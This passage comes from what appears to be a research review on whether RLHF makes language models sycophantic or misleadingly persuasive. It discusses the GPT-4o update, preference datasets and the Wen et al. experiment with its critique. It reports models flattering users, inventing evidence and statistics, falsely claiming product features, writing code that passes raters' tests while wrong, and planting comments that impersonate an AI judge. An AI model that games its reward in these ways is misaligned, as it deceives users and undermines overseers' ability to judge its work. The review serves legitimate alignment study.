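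During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to praise work that users liked. Selection and training thus moved one behaviour in opposite directions, as Papadatos and Freedman later found with Starling-RM. Some sycophancy was present at the start of reinforcement learning, as the stage-by-stage studies would lead us to expect. Sharma's team argue that training with a reward model that strongly penalized sycophancy should have removed it, but training with this one did not.

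They also made a more truthful version of the reward model without retraining it, by putting a short exchange before each conversation in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. Selecting responses with this version consistently gave less sycophantic answers. The original reward model could evidently tell flattery from truth to some extent, but its scores gave the difference less weight than they could have.

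For the hardest misconceptions, the team also selected from 4,096 answers by a model instructed to be sycophantic. Claude 2's reward model chose a sycophantic answer for about 75 percent of these misconceptions. An ideal judge that always preferred the truth would still have chosen a sycophantic answer for about 25 percent, presumably because none of the available answers was truthful.

### Separating warranted from unwarranted agreement

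*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates agreement with well-supported claims from agreement with poorly supported ones, which Sharma's regression does not. The researchers, at Meta, used an AI grader to find the claims in a user's message, judge how well the evidence supports them, and rate each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The grader also flagged answers that failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. Its labels matched the majority view of three of the researchers on 92 percent of 299 examples.

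The researchers applied the grader to three datasets. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers judge answers as if they had written the request themselves. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote on answers from two models in their own conversations. In Community Alignment, annotators from five countries choose among four answers, which the researchers split into pairs. The margin in the table below is how often the preferred answer was more agreeable minus how often it was less agreeable.

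| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Margin, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Margin, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Margin, contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
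| Margin, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Only the preferred answer agreed inappropriately | 8.8% | 10.9% | 6.6% |
| Only the rejected answer agreed inappropriately | 6.4% | 8.8% | 6.5% |

Much of the preference for agreement is harmless. Raters rightly like answers that confirm a valid claim, and they dislike answers that wrongly challenge a correct user. In Chatbot Arena, only the rejected answer wrongly challenged a correct user in 6.3 percent of pairs, and only the preferred answer did so in 2.2 percent. Bhattacharjee's team conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter from human feedback because people generally prefer agreement.

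That conclusion is fair, but the last two rows of the table give more evidence that preferences reward inappropriate agreement than the small overall gaps suggest. In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, the preferred answer was more likely to agree inappropriately by only about 2 percentage points. But in at least 80 percent of pairs, the two answers don't differ on this point, so a reward model can't learn anything about it from those pairs. Among the pairs that do differ, raters chose the answer with the inappropriate agreement about 55 percent of the time in Chatbot Arena and 58 percent in HH-RLHF. According to Shapira and colleagues' theory, even a preference this slight can matter under strong optimization pressure. In Community Alignment the figure was 50 percent, which leaves almost nothing for a model to exploit.

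These percentages only roughly indicate how much people reward agreement with errors. Bhattacharjee's comparison doesn't control for length or writing quality, either of which might explain why the inappropriate answer won. Sharma's regression does account for many other features, but not for whether the user was right.

The most striking number, +23.4 for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, is also one of the less secure because it depends on a single AI grader. Two other graders confirmed that the overall margin is positive in all three datasets, but the team did not repeat the breakdown by type of claim with them, and pairs of graders agreed on which answer was more agreeable only 54 to 61 percent of the time. Among Community Alignment's American annotators, the margin on invalid factual claims was also positive, at +10.1, although this comes from only 375 pairs.

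The margin also depends on what the user seems to want. When users in Chatbot Arena made an invalid claim but invited criticism, the margin fell to −3.5, so they slightly preferred to hear that they were wrong. The overall margin in Chatbot Arena rose from 7.8 points when little was at stake to 16.3 when agreeing with a mistake could do serious harm, but in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 to 2.9.

### How a fair preference can teach a general habit

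A reward can favour agreement with false beliefs even if raters usually prefer to see those beliefs corrected. Suppose users are right in 80 percent of the conversations in a dataset. When the user is right, raters choose the agreeing answer 75 percent of the time, and when the user is wrong, they choose the correcting answer 60 percent of the time. Agreement then wins 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 40 = 68 percent of all comparisons. A reward model that can't distinguish the two cases will therefore score agreement about 0.75 points higher on every prompt, including those where raters favoured correction.

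A reward model that could identify which claims were false would not make this mistake. Real reward models can do so only partly, since they detect easy misconceptions better than hard ones. Fein and colleagues had difficulty separating warranted from unwarranted agreement, which suggests that reward models do entangle the two.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train any models on the preference data, so they don't know how much it matters. If it is the main mechanism, much sycophancy exploits the reward model rather than the raters. Adding examples of users who are wrong would then help more than using more careful raters. The team recommends checking a dataset's balance and reweighting it before training.

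### Judges that value supportiveness

When an AI judge replaces the raters, the preference for agreement can come from the developers' instructions to the judge. Bhattacharjee's team tested this with 20 values, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. They had Claude Opus write a grading rubric for each value without mentioning sycophancy. Several rubrics rewarded it anyway. The one for social harmony favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, a second rubric rewarded the opposite.

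They then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, for 1,000 steps, each rewarded by a judge that followed one of the 40 rubrics. On test messages that tempt a model to agree when it shouldn't, the copies rewarded for the values agreed inappropriately 39.88 percent of the time on average, compared with 36.93 percent for the copies rewarded for the opposites. The 2.95-point gap is small, but it was positive for all 20 values and grew throughout training, from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.66 at step 500. It was largest for supportiveness, at almost 6 points.

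The team chose these values because a judge that prioritized them seemed likely to prefer sycophantic answers. When they picked 20 values at random, the gaps went in both directions. The experiment therefore shows that a well-meant rubric can reward sycophancy and that a model trained with it will learn to be sycophantic. It doesn't show how often this happens in practice. A copy trained with a neutral judge agreed inappropriately 37.89 percent of the time, so most of the behaviour didn't depend on the rubric.

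### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case outside the laboratory involved ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, over April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI published two explanations. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, it said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Three days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described the change in the reward. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary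 reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Before release, offline evaluations, in which the model answers prepared questions, showed no serious problems, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, which give the new model to a small share of users and compare the results, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and others worried about its change of tone. OpenAI decided to trust the users' response and released the update.

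By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It later promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

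The A/B tests were a poor safeguard because they measured much the same thing as the new reward. If users give higher ratings to a model that flatters them, that model will do well both in training and in the test meant to catch mistakes in training. Choosing which version to release by users' approval also adds a little more optimization pressure in the same direction.

### How far the episode isolates the reward

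The update is appealing as a natural experiment for testing the two readings, an event that changes one factor while leaving the others roughly as they were. GPT-4o had presumably learned from nearly the same human text before and after the update, since OpenAI describes its regular updates as new post-training of an already pretrained model. Yet the model became noticeably more sycophantic within one release, and less so when OpenAI restored the old version. An unchanged human prior can't explain that change by itself.

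However, the update changed several things at once. OpenAI lists improvements to user feedback, memory and "fresher data", and says each may have contributed. It doesn't say whether any of the fresher data went into pretraining. Restoring the old version reversed all the changes together, so it doesn't show which mattered. OpenAI also did not publish a version trained without the thumbs signal or any before-and-after measurements of sycophancy.

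Memory is a serious alternative explanation. OpenAI says that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though the company had no evidence that it did so broadly. In an experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph description of a fictional user before that user's message. This raised inappropriate agreement in GPT-4o from about 28 to 46 percent without any retraining. An update that only gave the model better information about its users could therefore have made it more sycophantic.

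The human prior also plays a role in OpenAI's own account. If the primary reward had been holding sycophancy in check, the model must already have had some tendency towards it. Weakening that reward could then have made the model more sycophantic even if the thumbs signal had been neutral. The thumbs signal may also have rewarded flattery directly. OpenAI thinks the signal probably amplified the shift, because user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", but called this an early assessment. The episode is good evidence that post-training can greatly change how sycophantic a model is, but only suggestive evidence that users' approval caused the change.

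### Whether people prefer sycophantic advice

Controlled experiments can vary the advice and hold everything else fixed. Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran two such experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read an AI response that either took the writer's side or agreed with the forum. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI model over eight rounds.

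In both experiments, people rated the quality of the sycophantic responses 9 percent higher and said they were 13 percent more likely to use the model again for similar questions. They also trusted it 6 to 9 percent more, depending on the kind of trust. Talking to the sycophantic model about their own conflicts made people rate themselves 25 percent more in the right than those who had talked to the other model, and made them 10 percent less willing to apologize or make amends.

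Participants didn't seem to notice the bias. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), an account of the journal version with more than 2,400 participants, reports that people rated the sycophantic and non-sycophantic models as equally objective. The sycophantic responses rarely told users outright that they were right. When one user asked about pretending to a girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed, the model called the behaviour "unconventional" and credited the user with a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

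In the live experiment, Cheng and colleagues compared the sycophantic model with a non-sycophantic one that they had instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. The conflicts were deliberately ambiguous, so some participants may well have been in the right. Their ratings show that people prefer support to condemnation, which is a weaker finding than a preference for comforting falsehoods over honest answers.

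Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 500 people try three unlabelled models in random order. The sycophantic model affirmed the user's views, another challenged them, and a neutral one presented several perspectives without taking sides. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6 percent chose the sycophantic model. These people tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging model tended to say it gave the most objective advice. In a separate experiment, people rated the sycophantic and neutral models about equally for practical advice and new perspectives.

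*ELEPHANT* (2025), the source of the advice benchmark used in the training-stage studies, compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and less direct language. They were no more likely to accept the user's framing, the measure closest to endorsing a false belief. People seem to reward warmth more reliably than endorsement of false beliefs, though a model trained on their choices may learn to provide both.

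There may also be a limit to how much sycophancy people reward. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested GPT-5.4-mini with instructions to put accuracy first (the "objective" version), with two sets of instructions that made it sycophantic to different degrees, and with no special instructions (the baseline). When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version was right 81.9 percent of the time, the baseline 59.6 percent, and the most sycophantic version 8.7 percent.

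About 400 people then discussed policy questions with one of the four versions or received its feedback on emails they had written. They found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but rated the sycophantic versions no higher than the baseline. With roughly 50 people per version in each task, Naveed and Fain could have missed a small difference. If the result holds, training on approval would make a blunt model agree about as much as ordinary models do, but would do little to increase agreement beyond that. This would help explain why ordinary models are sycophantic without agreeing with everything.

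### Whether a faithful record of preferences can be a flawed reward

Whether a reward is flawed depends on what its designers wanted. Someone could accept all these findings and still object, much as Byrnes does, that a reward isn't flawed if it accurately records what people like. But OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, so in April 2025 even a perfect record of users' approval would have been the wrong reward for OpenAI's purposes.

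The objection is weakest for independent raters, because developers ask them which answer is better, not which one they would enjoy receiving. When Sharma's crowdworkers chose a convincing endorsement of a misconception, their choice was recorded accurately, but it was a mistake by the standard they were trying to apply. Most of them would presumably have changed it if someone had shown them the facts.

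The objection is stronger when people rate replies to their own messages. A person who has had a terrible day may want sympathy, recognize it as sympathy, and give it a thumbs-up for that reason. Many of those who chose the sycophantic model in Ibrahim's experiment may also have knowingly wanted sympathy, as they valued the model for making them feel understood. If the developer also wanted to offer comfort, the rating and the reward are both working as intended.

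The same thumbs-up can come from a person who wanted an honest opinion and thinks they got one. Cheng's participants often described the sycophantic model as fair or free from bias. Their approval depended on a false belief about the advice. In Lang and colleagues' example, approval of a clean installation log can similarly depend on not knowing about a hidden error. A thumbs-up doesn't show whether the approval depends on a false belief, so a reward model learns to reward responses that earn either kind of approval.

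People's preferences can also change with time. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to one of the three models or to no AI. Over three weeks of conversations about personal matters, people who used the sycophantic model consistently found it more understanding and more helpful than users of the other models found theirs. But compared with the neutral group, they became slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale) and no more open to the possibility of being wrong. A rating given at the end of each conversation would record only the benefit. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, which should help with this problem, but not with false beliefs that the user never discovers.

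Users also want different things from a model. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some people who discussed ChatGPT online found its feedback meaningless once it would validate anything, while others welcomed its support and compared it to therapy. A reward averaged across users serves neither group well, and training on user feedback can also teach a model to treat some users differently from others.

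*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) questions the objection's premise. It argues that raters' responses often express no real preference, particularly on difficult questions of value, and that researchers should first check whether a person answers consistently. If someone would choose differently tomorrow, there is no settled preference for the reward to record. Unstable choices would mostly add noise, though, and would reward agreement only if the inconsistency tended to favour the user's view.

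### Data that would settle the question

Chatbot Arena's users, who rated their own conversations, gave the largest margin for agreement with invalid moral claims, as we would expect if people favor answers that flatter them. But HH-RLHF had the larger margin overall, and the datasets differ in their prompts and models as well as their raters. A proper test would keep the answers fixed and change only who judges them.

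Researchers could recruit people who hold a particular false belief and let them raise it in their own words. Each person would then choose between two responses matched for length, warmth and detail, one endorsing the belief and the other correcting it. Independent raters would judge the same pairs, some under the usual time limits and others with sources and no time limit. The original users would then see the evidence and choose again. Those who switched to the correction would have chosen the endorsement by mistake, while those who still chose the endorsement would have shown that they prefer agreement. A similar set of pairs in which the user is right would show how much of the preference for agreement is warranted.

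The next step would be to train copies of one model on each set of choices, with the same optimization pressure, and measure how often they endorse new false claims. If copies trained on users' first choices became more sycophantic than copies trained on well-informed raters' choices, the difference would come from what people approve of, not from human text. If training only on pairs in which the user was right had the same effect, the main cause would be how reward models generalize. OpenAI could run a simpler version by repeating the April 2025 update with and without the thumbs signal, keeping the memory, the data and the weight of the primary reward the same.

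## Does RLHF make wrong answers more convincing?

Sharma's crowdworkers sometimes chose a well-argued falsehood that they couldn't check. Using such choices as a reward signal might teach a model to argue better for wrong answers without teaching it to find right ones. Wen and colleagues tested this with human raters, and their experiment became the best-known evidence of misleading persuasion. Other researchers have since found serious faults in part of it.

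### The reading and programming experiments

Wen and colleagues chose two tasks where they could establish the true reward. The first used QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens on average. The model chose between the right answer to a question about a passage and the most tempting wrong one, then wrote an argument for its choice. The second used APPS, a collection of programming problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's unit tests, which check its output on given inputs against the expected output. Problems had 34 tests on average.

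The team used three training rewards:

- **Task-specific, for QuALITY.** A reward model learned to imitate people's judgements of whether an argued answer was right.
- **General, for QuALITY.** A reward model learned from votes in Chatbot Arena.
- **Two easy tests, for APPS.** The team had too few human judgements to train a reward model here. In a pilot study, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the team rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests in the dataset. This reward correlated with real raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as raters' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). True correctness correlated with them at only 0.49.

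The reading models started from Llama 2 7B and the programming model from DeepSeek-Coder 7B, both after SFT. The team recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students with Python experience to judge the results. The readers could consult the passage and had three minutes per answer, though reading the passage alone takes about a quarter of an hour at an ordinary speed. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. All raters earned more for correct verdicts, and none knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

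| | QuALITY, task-specific reward | QuALITY, general reward | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate, before and after RLHF | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Approval of wrong answers, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Raters whose error rate rose | 71% | 76% | 90% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. An error rate of 58.5 percent is worse than tossing a coin, but the team counted "not sure" as disapproval, so doubts about right answers counted as errors.

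The first two rows also show roughly how much of the extra approval went to wrong answers, because the error rate falls with each additional right answer approved and rises with each additional wrong one. On APPS, approval and the error rate rose by almost the same amount, so nearly all the extra approval went to wrong programs. On QuALITY with the general reward, wrong answers account for about 8.4 points of the 9.4-point rise in approval. With the task-specific reward, wrong answers gained about 10.8 points and right answers lost 4.8. If RLHF had merely taught the models to write more clearly, right answers should have gained approval too.

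The raters kept up their effort after RLHF. They used the full three minutes for the reading answers both before and after, and they spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds, up from 540).

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on the true reward, given only for right answers or for programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, and approval of wrong answers rose much less than under the flawed rewards. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the effect.

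### How the wrong answers won approval

The reading model made up evidence both before and after RLHF. This evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant before RLHF, but afterward it appeared to support the model's answers. In a question about funding open-access journals, the trained model backed the wrong answer with made-up statistics, which the rater cited as the reason for agreeing. The model also picked out real fragments of a passage that seemed to support the wrong answer, which could mislead even a rater who looked them up.

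The arguments also became more consistent. Before RLHF, an argument might start by supporting one answer and end by supporting the other, which revealed the error. After RLHF, the arguments supported the same answer throughout, and their faulty reasoning about cause and effect was harder to spot.

Before RLHF, wrong programs typically failed the first test a rater wrote. After RLHF, some wrong programs passed every test the rater tried, although the model had never trained on those tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed all of the rater's tests and the earlier model's program did not, even though the trained model's program passed only 26.8 percent of the dataset's tests, compared with 58.3 percent for the earlier model's.

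The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Raters who couldn't follow the code relied on their tests, which the programs were good at passing. The programs also contained fewer of the mistakes that raters look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

### The missing text

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the experiment's code, which they had planned to build on. They reproduced the training result for QuALITY with the general reward, in which the reward rose while accuracy slipped. But their trained models gave the same letter about 98 percent of the time, A in some runs and B in others. Even the SFT model that Wen's team released chose B in 88.5 percent of cases.

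The likely cause was that the training code cut each story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and cut versions and asked whether the cut one still contained enough to settle the question. GPT-4o answered no for 88.6 percent of training examples and 86.4 percent of validation examples. Llama 2 can take in at most 4,096 tokens, so some cutting was unavoidable, but far less than this.

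The reward models received even less: the question, the two options and the model's argument, but none of the story. With such limited input, the language model usually couldn't work out the answer, and the reward model couldn't check whether it was right. The reward model could still give a higher reward to an argument that sounded good.

Chandna and colleagues say that the original paper never mentions these conditions. An appendix table in that paper does list the reward model's inputs without the story, but it also omits the story from the language model's inputs, which did include part of it. A reader could therefore hardly have learned from the table what each model was given.

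The team then repeated the training with the full story available to both models. This required a newer language model, Llama 3.1 8B, which can handle much longer texts. They also changed the prompts so that the model reasoned before answering instead of afterwards. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas in the original experiment it fell from about 52 to 50 percent. The reward also rose, this time because the model got better at the task.

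The new prompts may have changed more than the order of the answer. They tell the reward model to score the answer for correctness and describe a checker that marks each quotation as genuine or not. A working checker would make invented quotations ineffective, and these were one of the main tricks in the original experiment.

### What happened when the cuts returned

To isolate the effect of the missing text, Chandna and colleagues cut the stories again and hid them from the reward model, but kept Llama 3.1 and the new prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance, yet they still found no reward hacking, which they defined as training reward rising while accuracy falls.

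The missing text therefore explains why the model didn't learn to answer correctly. It doesn't explain why accuracy fell in the original setup, because the text was missing in both cases. The newer model, the new prompts or chance variation between runs could have caused the difference. The team didn't have the resources to test these separately, since each run took eight high-end graphics processors about three days. In their summary, they nevertheless attribute the reward hacking "entirely" to the missing text, which this test contradicts.

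Their definition is also stricter than the original claim. Misleading persuasion requires approval to rise faster than correctness, but it doesn't require correctness to fall. A model whose accuracy stays at chance while its reward rises could be learning the kind of argument Wen and colleagues described. Only a study with human raters could show whether it was, and the re-examination didn't include one. It also covered only one of the three original settings.

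### Whether an uninformed rater is a bug

The original authors say, in a reply included in the forum version of the critique, that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate. They argue that popular training software commonly truncates text, and that companies with less computing power than the leading labs may still have to. They kept the story from the task-specific reward model because real raters with limited time can't check every answer against a long document. They also point out that they never instructed or rewarded the model to deceive people, and argue that a hackable reward doesn't by itself make the resulting behaviour intentional.

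The reply is partly right about the reward model. In Lang's theory, raters who see only part of what happens reward whatever looks good to them, and hurried raters are normal in RLHF. A fully informed reward model would have removed the flaw that the experiment was studying. But a rater with three minutes can still search for a quotation or skim the relevant page, which a reward model without the story cannot do. The people whose judgements trained the task-specific reward model also lacked the full story, but according to Chandna and colleagues they had a tool that identified genuine quotations. The simulated rater therefore had less information than the people it represented.

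Giving the language model only an extract of the story is much harder to defend. An experiment on misleading persuasion should show whether a model misleads people when it could instead earn approval by being right. In most cases here, the model didn't have that option. It had to pick an answer and argue for it, and it got no credit for admitting that the extract didn't settle the question. The cut is closer to a bug, because it turned the experiment into a test of how well a model learns to bluff when it has few other ways to earn approval.

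The reply also doesn't fit how Wen and colleagues described their work. They wrote that they studied "a standard RLHF pipeline" and distinguished their work from studies that use rewards designed to be hacked. We can still learn from a deliberately weakened reward, but we learn less about how often ordinary training goes wrong.

### What survives on each task

The human results on QuALITY still hold for these particular models. Raters with the story in front of them approved far more wrong answers after RLHF than before. Arguments that only had to satisfy a reward model without the story also worked on people who could consult it, so this is a rater exploit that carried over from a reward model to people.

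However, the QuALITY results are poor evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such exploits. When the model and the judge both had the text, training made the model more accurate. The control weakens this objection a little, because correctness improved under the true reward, presumably with the same cut stories. The model could therefore learn something about answering correctly even from those stories, but most of the examples gave it little to learn from.

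The APPS result is better supported. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that these limits could have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but say they would be somewhat surprised if the limits explained most of the effect. It is hard to see why the limits would help wrong programs pass tests that raters invented on the spot. Rewarding programs for passing two easy tests explains that directly, because the raters also checked programs with a few easy tests.

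The researchers also chose this reward themselves instead of learning it from human judgements. Developers could plausibly make the mistake of rewarding programs that survive a quick check, and the result shows what happens if they do. It doesn't show that a reward model trained on human preferences would make the same mistake. The study also had only ten raters, and the rise in their error rates was barely significant (p = 0.049).

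### Models that had the facts

The main weakness of the QuALITY experiment was that the model lacked the facts. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) controlled what the model knew. The model played a shopping assistant for a customer who wanted a particular feature but could see only the prices. The researchers varied the assistant's private information about whether the cheapest product had that feature. They compared Llama 3 8B before and after RLHF that rewarded the user's immediate satisfaction.

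| The assistant's information about the feature | Claims the product has it, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not stated | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

In the last row, the model made the false claim two-thirds of the time, even though its prompt contained the correct answer and it didn't have to guess.

Liang and colleagues also checked whether RLHF had simply made the model worse at understanding the product information. They asked it multiple-choice questions about the products and treated the probability it gave to a statement as its belief. They then calculated

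*BI* = 1 − |*r*|,

where *r* is the correlation between the model's beliefs and what it claimed to the customer. They call this the Bullshit Index, after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech that is indifferent to truth. The index is 0 if the claims follow the beliefs perfectly, and also if they always state the opposite, as a consistent liar would. It is 1 if the claims are unrelated to the beliefs. RLHF raised it by 0.285. The model's beliefs changed less than its willingness to report them.

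More than 80 percent of responses earned the top satisfaction rating after RLHF, a 48 percent increase. But customers made worse decisions, especially when the assistant paltered, which means using true statements to mislead, such as praising an investment fund's past returns while leaving out the risks. A paltering response lowered the value of the customer's decision by 0.49 on the researchers' scale before RLHF and by 0.89 afterwards, when it did more harm than any other type of misleading language they measured.

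These results also have limits. An AI judge classified the responses, and people doing the same job barely agreed with each other about what counted as bullshit, though the judge matched the majority human view in 70 to 90 percent of cases. The shop was also designed to make honest answers disappointing, since the customer would be happiest to hear that the cheapest product had everything they wanted. On a broader set of 100 assistant roles, RLHF increased the four kinds of misleading language by only about 8 to 10 percent each, compared with 27 to 58 percent in the shop.

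*RLHS* (2025), an earlier paper by much of the same team, describes how they trained these models and the effect of changing when feedback was given. With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose throughout training while the real value to the customer fell sharply. When feedback followed a simulation of how the purchase had turned out, real value rose and the model disclosed that products lacked the requested feature. This comparison is the best evidence here for the reward-gaming reading, because the human prior was the same in both cases but the model learned to mislead only when feedback came too early to reflect the truth.

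### Rewarding persuasion directly

RLHF rewards persuasion only as a side effect, so experiments that reward it deliberately can show how much less truthful that reward makes a model. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment with 76,977 people in Britain in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Participants discussed a political issue with a model that was trying to change their minds, and rated their agreement with statements on the issue before and after. The researchers used 56,283 of these conversations to train a reward model that predicted how much a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the language model wrote at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one that the reward model scored highest.

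On two Llama models, selecting replies for their effect on people made conversations 2.32 percentage points more persuasive and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Supervised fine-tuning, which trained the models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, instead raised accuracy by 4.89 points and did not significantly increase persuasion.

A comparison between two versions of GPT-4o found a much larger drop in accuracy. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI doesn't publish its training methods, so it is unclear what caused the difference.

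Hackenburg and colleagues found little evidence that false claims themselves made models more persuasive. When they told a model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The models persuaded people mainly by offering a lot of information, and the more they offered, the more of it tended to be wrong. The false claims seem to be a by-product of making many claims, whereas the false product claims in the shop were what pleased the customer. Rewarding persuasion can therefore make models less accurate even if false claims are no more convincing than true ones.

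Optimization pressure was modest in that experiment because the system only chose among a dozen or so replies. Reinforcement learning can apply much more. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), two small Qwen3 models earned reward solely for changing a simulated listener's beliefs. Against a stubborn listener, the larger model's average effect on belief rose from 0.37 to 0.86, while the number of claims it fabricated more than doubled. After 100 training steps, the rate of false information was 0.73 in training with a neutral listener and nearly 1.0 with a stubborn one. The fabrication also spread to settings outside the training. But the listener was a model with no reliable way to check the claims, and it may have been easier to fool than a person.

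Training pressure also matters when the judge has all the information it needs. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems using a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The judge could read the whole problem and solution, and the reward was the share of its eight votes that called the final answer correct. Accuracy rose to about 73 percent at first. With further training it fell, while the reward kept rising and the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The decline came sooner when the researchers weakened the judge.

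This result limits what we can conclude from Chandna's corrected run. A model may learn the honest part of a task first, because that earns a lot of reward, and start exploiting the judge once honest progress slows. The rise from 49 to 72 percent may have been only the first of these phases. Giving the judge the full text fixes one weakness, but the judge can still be less capable than the model it is judging.

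### A replication with human raters

A decisive replication would use one modern language model and vary only what the model and its judge can consult. The model would have the full story in every condition, so it could always earn approval honestly. One reward model would learn from raters who had three minutes with the story, and another from raters with unlimited time. A third condition would use the true reward. Each reward model would need the same access to the story as its raters, for instance only the pages they opened. Neither team ran this experiment. The original task-specific reward model learned from people who had no time limit, and Chandna's reward model learned general preferences from Chatbot Arena.

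Separate conditions could then each change one thing, by cutting the language model's story, returning to Llama 2, or restoring the old order of answering before reasoning. New raters would judge right and wrong answers to the same questions, sampled at several points in training, including some well after accuracy had stopped rising. This would show whether approval rose more for wrong answers than for right ones. For programming, the reward should come from a model trained on raters' real verdicts, and problem descriptions should not be cut short.

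If a reward based on hurried raters' judgments made wrong answers more convincing, and one based on unhurried raters' judgments didn't, the original claim would hold for models that had an honest alternative. If the effect appeared only when the model's own text was cut, the bug would be the cause. If the effect appeared with Llama 2 but not with newer models, that would suggest the starting policy matters more than the reward-gaming interpretation allows.

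### Errors that stay hidden from the rater

Kenton's model learned an exploit almost as easy to see as the boat's circling. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions included comments impersonating the judge or the critic from the team's other experiments. These comments fooled the AI judge, but a person reading a few solutions would notice them at once. The judge's written evaluations also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 during training, another sign that something had gone wrong.

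The wrong programs in Wen and colleagues' study are different because they fool the people most likely to notice the errors. The errors are easy to see with an answer key, but people use approval as a reward when they don't have one. Developers often catch reward gaming by reading a few outputs themselves. Wen and colleagues warn that this won't work against convincing errors, because developers can be fooled too. Developers would see approval rising and conclude that the model was improving.

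One way to expose such errors is to train a critic to look for them. Kenton and colleagues trained the same Gemini model to also act as a critic, rewarding it when the judge rejected a solution. The judge then stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked about two points higher and didn't decline afterward. But the critic can also learn to mislead. In early runs without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at length, and with a weaker judge it invented quotations from the solutions it was criticizing.

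Another approach is to look inside the model with a probe, as Papadatos and Freedman did to detect sycophancy. Wen and colleagues tried this on their own model, but the probe did little better than chance, even after they tried to improve the method. A similar probe had scored 99.3 percent, where 50 is chance, at detecting flawed code from a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write such code when a trigger appeared in the prompt.

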